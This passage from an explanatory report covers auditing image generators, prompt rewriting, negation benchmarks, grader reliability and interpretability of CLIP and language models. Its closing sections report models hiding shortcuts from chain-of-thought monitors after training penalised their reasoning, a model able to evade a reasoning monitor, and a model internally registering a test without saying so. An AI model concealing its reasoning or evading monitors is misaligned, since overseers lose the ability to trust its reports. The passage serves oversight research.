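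Raghavan does not say whether the tuning changed a model's weights or the text that Gemini sent to Imagen 2, the generator behind the feature. Either could have produced the same pictures. An overseer reading a log of the generator's input would see any words added to the prompts, but not a change to the weights.

*Lens* calls prompt rewriting standard practice in modern image generators, and providers now document it for developers, with different amounts of disclosure:

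- OpenAI's *Image generation* guide explains that the main language model automatically revises the prompt, and that developers can retrieve the revised version.
- Microsoft does not let customers turn off rewriting for DALL-E 3 on its Azure service, but always returns the new text.
- Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a rewriter for Imagen that is on by default. Developers can turn it off, but they get the rewritten text back only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words.
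- Google's Gemini also rewrites prompts for the video model Veo by default, according to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, whose instructions for turning this off apply to Veo 2.

Users of an app built on one of these services see the rewritten prompt only if the developer chooses to show it. Google's 30-word limit also leaves no record of what the generator received for the longest and most specific requests.

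Google's example shows how much a rewriter can add. The 18-word prompt describes a Van Gogh-style oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The service generated two pictures, each from a different rewritten prompt of more than 100 words. One rewrite specified a tuxedo and the other a black suit, both with a white shirt and a bow tie, though formal clothes could also have meant a ball gown.

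Prompt rewriting complicates the one-word experiment. If an auditor changes "doctor" to "nurse" and the rewriter then produces two unrelated paragraphs, any difference between the pictures could come from the paragraphs rather than the changed word. The auditor has to either turn the rewriter off or record the rewritten text and average over many runs. With DALL-E 3 on Azure, only the second option is available.

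A provider could also rewrite prompts for safety. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes Google's Nano Banana Pro as using "implicit sanitization", which changes prompts so that the pictures are safer. On a benchmark of risky prompts, Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52%, compared with 40% for Seedream 4.5, which tended either to block a request or to produce something highly toxic or disturbing. Rewriting a prompt without telling the user may well be better for most users than refusing it, but someone who sees only the typed prompt and a mild picture can't tell whether the provider changed the words or trained the generator to avoid unsafe content.

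The words that guide an image can also come from outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, introduced in April 2026, can add live web search results and turn a basic prompt into a researched picture. A complete record of the request would have to include those search results.

### Requests that are partly pictures

An overseer can learn almost nothing from the prompt "put her in the second photo" without seeing the photos, which is why OpenAI's monitor examines text and pictures together. The text log alone is becoming less informative as users express more of a request in other ways. With Images 2.6, released in November 2026, developers can mark on an image where they want a change, and users can start an animation from a rough sketch.

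Animated outputs are similarly hard to check. Arab48's *ChatGPT Gets New Tools to Create and Edit Animated Images* (2026), an Arabic news report, covers the system card for Images 2.6. In the card, OpenAI warns that an animation can break the rules through its motion or frame order even when every frame is acceptable, and admits that such cases are still hard to detect. In a test on 3,077 difficult prompts for images, the safeguards missed forbidden content in 1.72% of cases for one version and 2.14% for the other, with no statistically significant overall change from Images 2.5.

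One remedy is to turn the other material back into words. For the video model Sora 2, OpenAI runs its safety models on the prompt and the video frames, and also on transcripts of the sound and written descriptions of the scene. Transcripts are easy to search, and text filters can process them. But a scene description, like most captions, may leave out the exact movement, and an animation may break the rules through its movement.

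Pictures can also contain writing, so a filter that covered only text messages would miss instructions drawn inside an image. To test whether Images 2.5 could give dangerous help with biology or hacking, OpenAI had the model draw its working and its answer inside an image, then graded the answer. The model stayed below the company's "High" capability thresholds in both areas. OpenAI still blocks pictures that break an image version of its biological safety policy.

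### What the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a nurse at work" doesn't specify age, sex or skin colour, but a picture of a nurse has to show them. The generator fills in these details from its training data, just as it fills in the blades of grass on a lawn. Raghavan gives the example of a user who asks for football players and probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

Classifier-free guidance can exaggerate any pattern in the data, as in the earlier example of close-ups and distant views of birds. If 80% of the nurses a model generates without extra guidance are women, a guidance scale of 3 could raise that to more than 98%.

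This skew is visible only across many pictures, because each request for a nurse is harmless and a picture of a woman fits it. An auditor therefore has to generate many pictures from the same prompt and count. If 90 of 100 pictures of one occupation show men and 80 of 100 do for another, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so detecting smaller differences requires several hundred pictures per prompt. The auditor can also change a word that should make no difference, or only a limited one. The "toys for girls" prompt that Nichol and colleagues gave GLIDE was a small test of this kind.

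Even with a large sample, the auditor faces two problems. The people in the pictures don't exist, so the auditor can classify them only by how they look to whoever labels them. The auditor also has to choose a standard to compare the counts with. The actual workforce, the general population and equal shares are all defensible, and a generator can match one while missing the others.

Correcting the defaults is harder than measuring them. The correction has to apply only when a prompt leaves a characteristic open, and a prompt can settle a characteristic indirectly by naming a place or a century. Google's tuning failed to distinguish these cases.

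### Asking for something to be absent

A model can also fail to meet a clearly stated requirement, as when robots told to pick up the milk went for the ketchup. Image generators fail this way most reliably when asked to leave something out, probably because captions describe what is in a picture. Few people caption a photo "a desk without a lamp", so during training the word "lamp" nearly always came with a picture of one.

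Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested this with 4,800 prompts built from fixed templates. A typical pair is "a photo of a red cup" and "a photo of a non-red cup". Others negate a material, a position, a distance or a comparison of sizes. Every object in the prompt has to appear, so a generator can't pass by leaving out the cup. They generated four pictures per prompt with each of eleven model configurations, 211,200 in all. For prompts with a single requirement, some of the results were:

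| Generator | Positive requirement met | Negated requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 does better on negated requirements mainly because it is a weak generator. A model that often fails to draw a backpack above a parking meter when asked will also often satisfy a request not to draw one there. Elfatairy and colleagues therefore warn against ranking models by the size of the drop.

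Success fell most for colour, from an average of 85.0% across the models for "red" to 31.3% for "non-red". The benchmark uses ten colours, so a generator that ignored the phrase "non-red" and coloured its cups at random would pass about 90% of the time. Naming a colour to exclude it therefore seems to make it more likely to appear. The benchmark uses colours plausible for each object, which might account for part of the effect. A control prompt that just asked for "a cup" would settle the question, but Elfatairy and colleagues leave that for future work.

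Scores for distance hardly changed (45.8% against 43.2%), and scores for depth rose slightly when the statements were negated, from 41.7% to 44.0%. The rise is mostly an artefact of scoring, since over half of the negated depth statements that passed did so only because the software couldn't establish that either object was in front.

Gautam and colleagues found the same fault across a much larger set of objects and kinds of wording. People still saw the unwanted thing in 87.3% of the images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image made from prompts excluding it. The generators almost never both left a thing out when it was requested and included it when it was excluded. Negation was easiest when the prompt used a word with the opposite meaning, such as "dirty" for "not clean", and for all three open models it was hardest with forms like "no streetlights". Changing the text encoder may not fix this. When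 Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, its overall score rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, although the two runs also used different guidance scales.

Many services offer a separate box for a negative prompt, where the user types "lamp" to keep lamps out. The usual method puts this text n in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

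$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x, n) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x, c) - \epsilon(x, n)\big]$$

With s above 1, each step moves away from the prediction for "lamp" and towards the prediction for the main prompt c. This subtraction replaces the word "without", so the model doesn't have to process negation. The log has to record whether each word came from the main prompt or the negative prompt. Otherwise, an overseer who searches for "gun" will find both people who wanted one in the picture and people who wanted to keep one out.

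### Similar models on both sides of the test

People can't review all 211,200 pictures, so software grades most of them, but the graders often learned from the same kinds of captions as the generators. In Lens, a model based on SigLIP 2 filtered out watermarked training pictures, CLIP embeddings identified near-duplicates, and GPT-4.1 wrote the captions. If such models share a weakness, a generator can pick it up in training and a related grader can fail to detect it.

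A grader's score becomes even less trustworthy when the grader is also used to improve the system. Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures, of which 60 match their prompts, and a grader accepts 95% of the matching pictures and 20% of the others. It accepts 57 matching pictures and 8 that don't match. If the system keeps only those 65, the grader's score rises to 100%, while the true figure is 88%. Running the same grader again can't reveal the 8 errors, because it has already accepted them. OpenAI ran into a related problem with GLIDE, when CLIP guidance got better CLIP scores than classifier-free guidance but human raters preferred the pictures made with classifier-free guidance.

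Negation exposes the weakness clearly, since CLIP is poor at it too. Gautam and colleagues tried to avoid this by never giving a grader a negated phrase. For both pictures in a pair, they asked how strongly the picture shows a lamp. Writing R⁺ for the answer when the prompt requested the lamp and R⁻ for the answer when it excluded it, their score is

$$\text{NSI} = R^{+} - R^{-}$$

A perfect generator and a perfect grader would together score 1. With CLIP alone as the grader, none of the three open generators scored above 0.004. CLIP gave nearly the same rating whether or not the lamp was supposed to be there, so its ratings could not show whether a generator had succeeded.

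They therefore took the median of three programs: CLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, and an object detector. GPT-Image-1.5 then scored 0.093 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 0.090, while the open generators scored at most 0.038. These numbers still look worse than the pictures, because only the question-answering model reacted much to the change of prompt. Here is an invented case in which the generator removes the lamp completely:

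| Grader | Lamp requested | Lamp excluded |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Object detector | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The score is only 0.10, so 0.093 does not mean that GPT-Image-1.5 succeeds 9% of the time. It is more useful to compare generators. On the same 1,200 prompt pairs, GPT-Image-1.5 scored about three and a half times the open models' average of 0.027.

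Human raters confirmed that unwanted things usually stay in the picture, but they counted 6.2% of the pairs from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image as full successes, compared with 0.5% for the software. Gautam and colleagues did not show the raters pictures from the closed generators, so GPT-Image-1.5's lead rests on automatic scores.

Elfatairy and colleagues compared graders more directly. They had 36 people label 600 of the pictures, three people to each, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is complete agreement. The benchmark's own software, which finds the objects and measures their colour and position, scored 72.0 against the majority of the three people. The best vision-language model scored 74.3. One person compared with the majority of the other two scored 65.6, so people also disagreed with each other a good deal.

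The vision-language models' performance depended on how the question was phrased. They did fairly well when asked "Is the bench wooden?" about a picture that should show a non-wooden one. All eight did worse when asked "Is the bench non-wooden?", and one fell from 69.0 to 50.2. A model that has trouble with "non-wooden" in a question is a poor choice for grading whether another model followed it in a prompt. The benchmark's software, which doesn't answer questions, isn't fully independent either. It judges colours and materials with SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, and the team set some of its thresholds using 140 of the same 600 pictures, which probably raises its agreement score a little.

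Safety figures depend on graders in the same way. OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 come from an automatic evaluation, and the company notes that its labels may contain errors. The evaluation labelled 77.0% of the outcomes safe. If 1% of those labels were wrong, unsafe pictures that got through would make up 1.86% of all outcomes instead of 1.09%. People checking 1,000 of the pictures labelled safe would then find about ten unsafe ones.

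## Explaining a model's internals in words

A log of prompts and pictures leaves out the numbers the model computes between them, and researchers have tried to describe these in words as well. CLIP makes this unusually easy because its joint embedding space holds both pictures and phrases. A researcher can take a vector the image network adds to that space, compare it with the embeddings of many phrases, and use the closest phrase as its name.

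### Splitting CLIP's image embedding into parts

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, named parts of CLIP's image network this way. They used OpenCLIP, a public re-creation of CLIP, with a vision transformer as its image network. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so the final embedding is a sum. An attention layer's output is itself a sum over its heads and over the patches of the picture. Writing c for what head h in layer l adds from patch i, once the network has converted it to the joint space, the image embedding is

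$$x = x_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{l,h,i}$$

Here x₀ covers everything else, mainly the outputs of the small networks that follow each attention layer. To find out which parts mattered, the team replaced a part's contribution with its average over many pictures, which removes information specific to any one picture. Doing this to all the small networks at once lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.3% to only 74.1%. The early attention layers also added little directly, which left 64 heads in the last four layers.

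The team then needed phrases. They had ChatGPT write general descriptions of images, added more of the kinds that seemed useful, and ended up with 3,498 sentences. For each head, their method, TextSpan, works as follows:

1. Run many pictures through CLIP and record what the head adds to each embedding.
2. Multiply each phrase's embedding by each of these outputs, which gives every phrase one score per picture.
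3. Choose the phrase whose scores vary most from picture to picture.
4. Subtract that phrase's direction from the head's outputs and from the other phrases, then return to step 2.

The method looks for variation because a head that adds the same thing to every picture doesn't help tell pictures apart. Looking for variation also limits the harm from the modality gap.

For an invented example, suppose a head's outputs have only two numbers: (3, 1) for a red ball, (3, −1) for a red box, (−3, 1) for a blue ball and (−3, −1) for a blue box. The list contains three phrases, with embeddings (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1):

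| Phrase | Red ball | Red box | Blue ball | Blue box | Variance | Variance after removing "a red object" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red object" | 3.00 | 3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 | 9.00 | – |
| "a crimson object" | 3.16 | 2.60 | −2.60 | −3.16 | 8.37 | 0.08 |
| "a round object" | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TextSpan picks "a red object" first. "A crimson object" scores almost as high, but it means nearly the same thing, so step 4 removes most of the variance it could explain. "A round object" therefore comes second. The head deals mainly with colour and a little with shape.

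Many of the real heads had an obvious theme:

| Theme | Some of the top phrases |
|---|---|
| Places in the world | "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Textures | "Artwork with woven basket design" |
| Letters | "A photo with the letter V" |

To check that the phrases covered most of what the heads do, the team kept only the part of each head's output that its 60 phrases could express and replaced the rest of the network's output with its average. ImageNet accuracy was still 72.8%. The phrases also did better than the same number of common single words or random directions. However, some heads had no clear theme.

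Users can choose what "similar" means in an image search by comparing pictures by the output of a themed head. A colour head finds pictures with the same colours, and a counting head finds pictures with the same number of objects.

### Removing the heads for place

The most useful test of the names used Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographed waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. Image models often misclassify a waterbird on land because they have learned to associate waterbirds with water.

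Since CLIP scores a class by multiplying two embeddings, the heads' contributions to the score add up. In an invented example, CLIP sees a heron in a forest, and we subtract its "landbird" score from its "waterbird" score. The heads for shape and colour might contribute 0.04 to the difference, the heads for place −0.06, and everything else 0.01. The total is −0.01, so CLIP chooses "landbird". If the heads for place contribute 0 on average, replacing their outputs with their average changes the total to 0.05, and CLIP chooses "waterbird".

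Gandelsman and colleagues read through the phrases, marked the heads that seemed to deal with place and did exactly this replacement. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background CLIP found hardest. For comparison, they also removed ten heads at random, and reported the best of five tries:

| Image network | Unchanged | Ten random heads removed | Heads for place removed |
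|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Medium | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| Large | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The medium network gained 25 points with no further training. Removing random heads added 10 points, so part of the improvement may not depend on the names, but removing the heads for place worked clearly better at every size. Even with this method, the large network still did worse than chance on its hardest group.

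### Neurons for a drawing, a photograph and a word

A neuron is a single number inside a network, calculated from the numbers in the previous layer. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found neurons in CLIP that each respond to one subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man and a picture of the written word "spider".

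CLIP's training explains this fairly well. A photo of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and a poster with "spider" printed on it tend to come with captions that contain the word, so training pushes the image network to treat them alike.

The same neurons help explain how a written label can mislead CLIP, as with the apple that it classified as an iPod. A word written on an object can trigger much the same activity as the thing it names. Goh and colleagues also found a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and they got CLIP to classify a photo of a dog as a piggy bank by drawing dollar signs over it. A name like "piggy bank", chosen from photographs of piggy banks, is accurate, but readers would not have predicted this error from it because it leaves out the neuron's response to dollar signs.

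### Maps of words and regions

Another common explanation is a heat map that links a word to parts of a picture. In a generator with cross-attention, every position in the picture has a weight for each word of the prompt. If a researcher plots the weights for "bird" on the picture's grid, the bright area often has the shape of the bird.

Such a map shows where the generator sent information from a word, but not what the information did there. Suppose one position gives "bird" a weight of 0.9 and "red" a weight of 0.1. The position receives each word's values multiplied by that word's weight. If the relevant value is 0.1 for "bird" and 5 for "red", the words contribute 0.09 and 0.5, so "red" contributes over five times as much even though it looks unimportant on the map. Later layers can also leave what arrives unused. The embedding of one word may also carry information about others, as when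 T5's embedding of "triangle" gave a generator the information that something belonged above the triangle.

Maps of the image regions CLIP relies on have a similar problem. One way to make them is to compare the text with the final embedding of every image patch. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that CLIP calculates its score from a single extra token, which gathers information from the whole picture, and not from the final patch embeddings. This may be why such comparisons can rate the background as closer to the text than the object is.

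Zhao and colleagues instead use the gradient of the score with respect to the features at each place. They judge a map by deleting pixels from the picture, or adding them to an empty one, in the order the map ranks them. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly when they delete pixels and rise quickly when they add them. But the score might also fall simply because a photo with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. The same method can rate words. For a photo with the text "A dog is playing with frisbee", the words that mattered most were "dog" and "frisbee", which fits the evidence that CLIP matches captions largely by their nouns.

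Gandelsman and colleagues made maps by adding up the contributions to CLIP's embedding from each image patch. On 4,276 photographs in which people had outlined the objects, the maps correctly labeled 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best of six other methods. The maps are good at finding objects, but matching outlines is a doubtful way to judge explanations. If CLIP called the heron a landbird because of the forest, a map that outlined the heron would be wrong about the reason. The maps have an advantage over attention weights because the contributions add up to the embedding that CLIP uses, but they leave out indirect effects, such as an early layer changing what a later one does.

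### How a name can go wrong

TextSpan can return only phrases from its list. Without "a round object" on the list, the second choice in the earlier example would be "a crimson object", even though step 4 has removed everything from that phrase except the part that separates balls from boxes. TextSpan would then label a shape direction with a colour. The only sign of the mistake in the output would be that the phrase explains little of the remaining variation.

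A name can also fit the examples a researcher looks at and still be too broad. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 200 pictures out of 100,000, and 190 of the 200 show dogs. If the collection contains 10,000 pictures of dogs, the neuron responds strongly to fewer than 2% of them, so it probably stands for something narrower than "dogs", such as a dog in mid-air. Names can be too narrow as well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a pattern of activity in a language model that researchers had named "God", but that also appeared on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text and on text with no apparent connection.

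How often this happens is in dispute. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with minor related ones. (A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each counts as a pole.) thezvi's *I Can See Everything* collects the reactions, which ranged from announcements of a historic breakthrough to some interpretability researchers' view that the work was merely fine. thezvi considers the result important but warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% of neurons explained to 90%, since the two figures measure different things.

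Even a correct name doesn't show that the model uses the information. The robot policies that encoded "milk" still fetched the ketchup. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Grant and colleagues (2026) that used several tools to search for named features in robot policies. These tools included sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity as a long list of features with only a few active at once. The study also found that the kind of prompt was easy to read from π0.5's activity but had little influence on the robot's behaviour.

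Establishing that a part does what its name suggests requires changing something and seeing what follows:

- Remove the part, or set it to its average. Performance should suffer where the name says it will, and more than when random parts go. The Waterbirds test was of this kind.
- Strengthen it, or add its direction to an input that lacks it. The named thing should appear in the output.
- Copy its activity from one input to another. The output should change to match the first input in that respect only.
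- Change only the named property of the input. The part should respond. This tests whether the name describes the part, but not whether the rest of the model uses it.

Heat maps are still useful for deciding where to intervene. Wang and colleagues sorted words and image patches into categories, such as "word for the arrangement" and "patches of the first shape", and averaged more than 10 million attention maps to get a score for each head and pair of categories. They used the scores to find a few heads, then disabled them and showed that the generator relied on them to place shapes.

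Words may not be the best way to describe every part of a model. Jiang and colleagues applied the step that robot policies use to produce a movement to earlier layers, which gave a rough movement for each layer. An unrelated sentence changed these early movements most, a request for another visible object changed them less, and a noun for something absent changed them least. So the request did affect the calculation of the movement, and its effect can be measured in the same units as the robot's output.

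### Turning a language model's activity into text

A language model already works with text, so researchers can have one describe its own internal activity without a joint space or a list of phrases. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic did this with two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy, V, takes the numbers h from one point inside the model and writes a description, V(h). The second copy, R, reads only that description and tries to recover h. Training rewards both copies for making R(V(h)) close to h.

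The second copy can't reconstruct h from a description that says nothing about it, so the training favours informative text. But it doesn't directly reward text that is true or even readable. A false sentence isn't penalised if the second copy can still recover h, and in principle the two copies could develop a code that misleads a human reader.

The descriptions read like plausible interpretations, and Anthropic found that they became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models it tested. They included details about a user that the model could infer from the conversation, such as the user's occupation. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although its written output did not mention this. The descriptions work best as leads to follow up, and the team confirmed such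 findings with other methods.

Other tools produce single words. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses the effect of small changes at one layer to work out which words that layer's activity stands for. The calculation averages over positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their improved version mostly discards these positions and also filters out words that don't belong.

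In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is going well enough that Anthropic uses it to monitor deployed models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

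### Training against written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, the chain of thought, is much easier to read than anything inside the network. Like the plans that Gemini Robotics 1.5 writes before it moves, the text may not reflect what determines the result, but it is still clearly useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o, given only a prompt, was very effective at reading another model's chain of thought to catch it cheating on its tasks, because the text often stated the intention to cheat outright.

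Training can destroy the usefulness of a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged by the written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

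A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training doesn't distinguish between the two. Written reasoning therefore stops being good evidence once training targets it, just as CLIP's score did. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Such a rule has proved hard to keep. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An overseer would need to know about it to judge how far to trust these models' written reasoning.

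Monitoring a model's written reasoning is somewhat more reliable on hard tasks, because a model that needs to write to solve a problem can leave less out. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's summary of Google's safety report, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This advantage shrinks as models get better at solving problems without writing, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.
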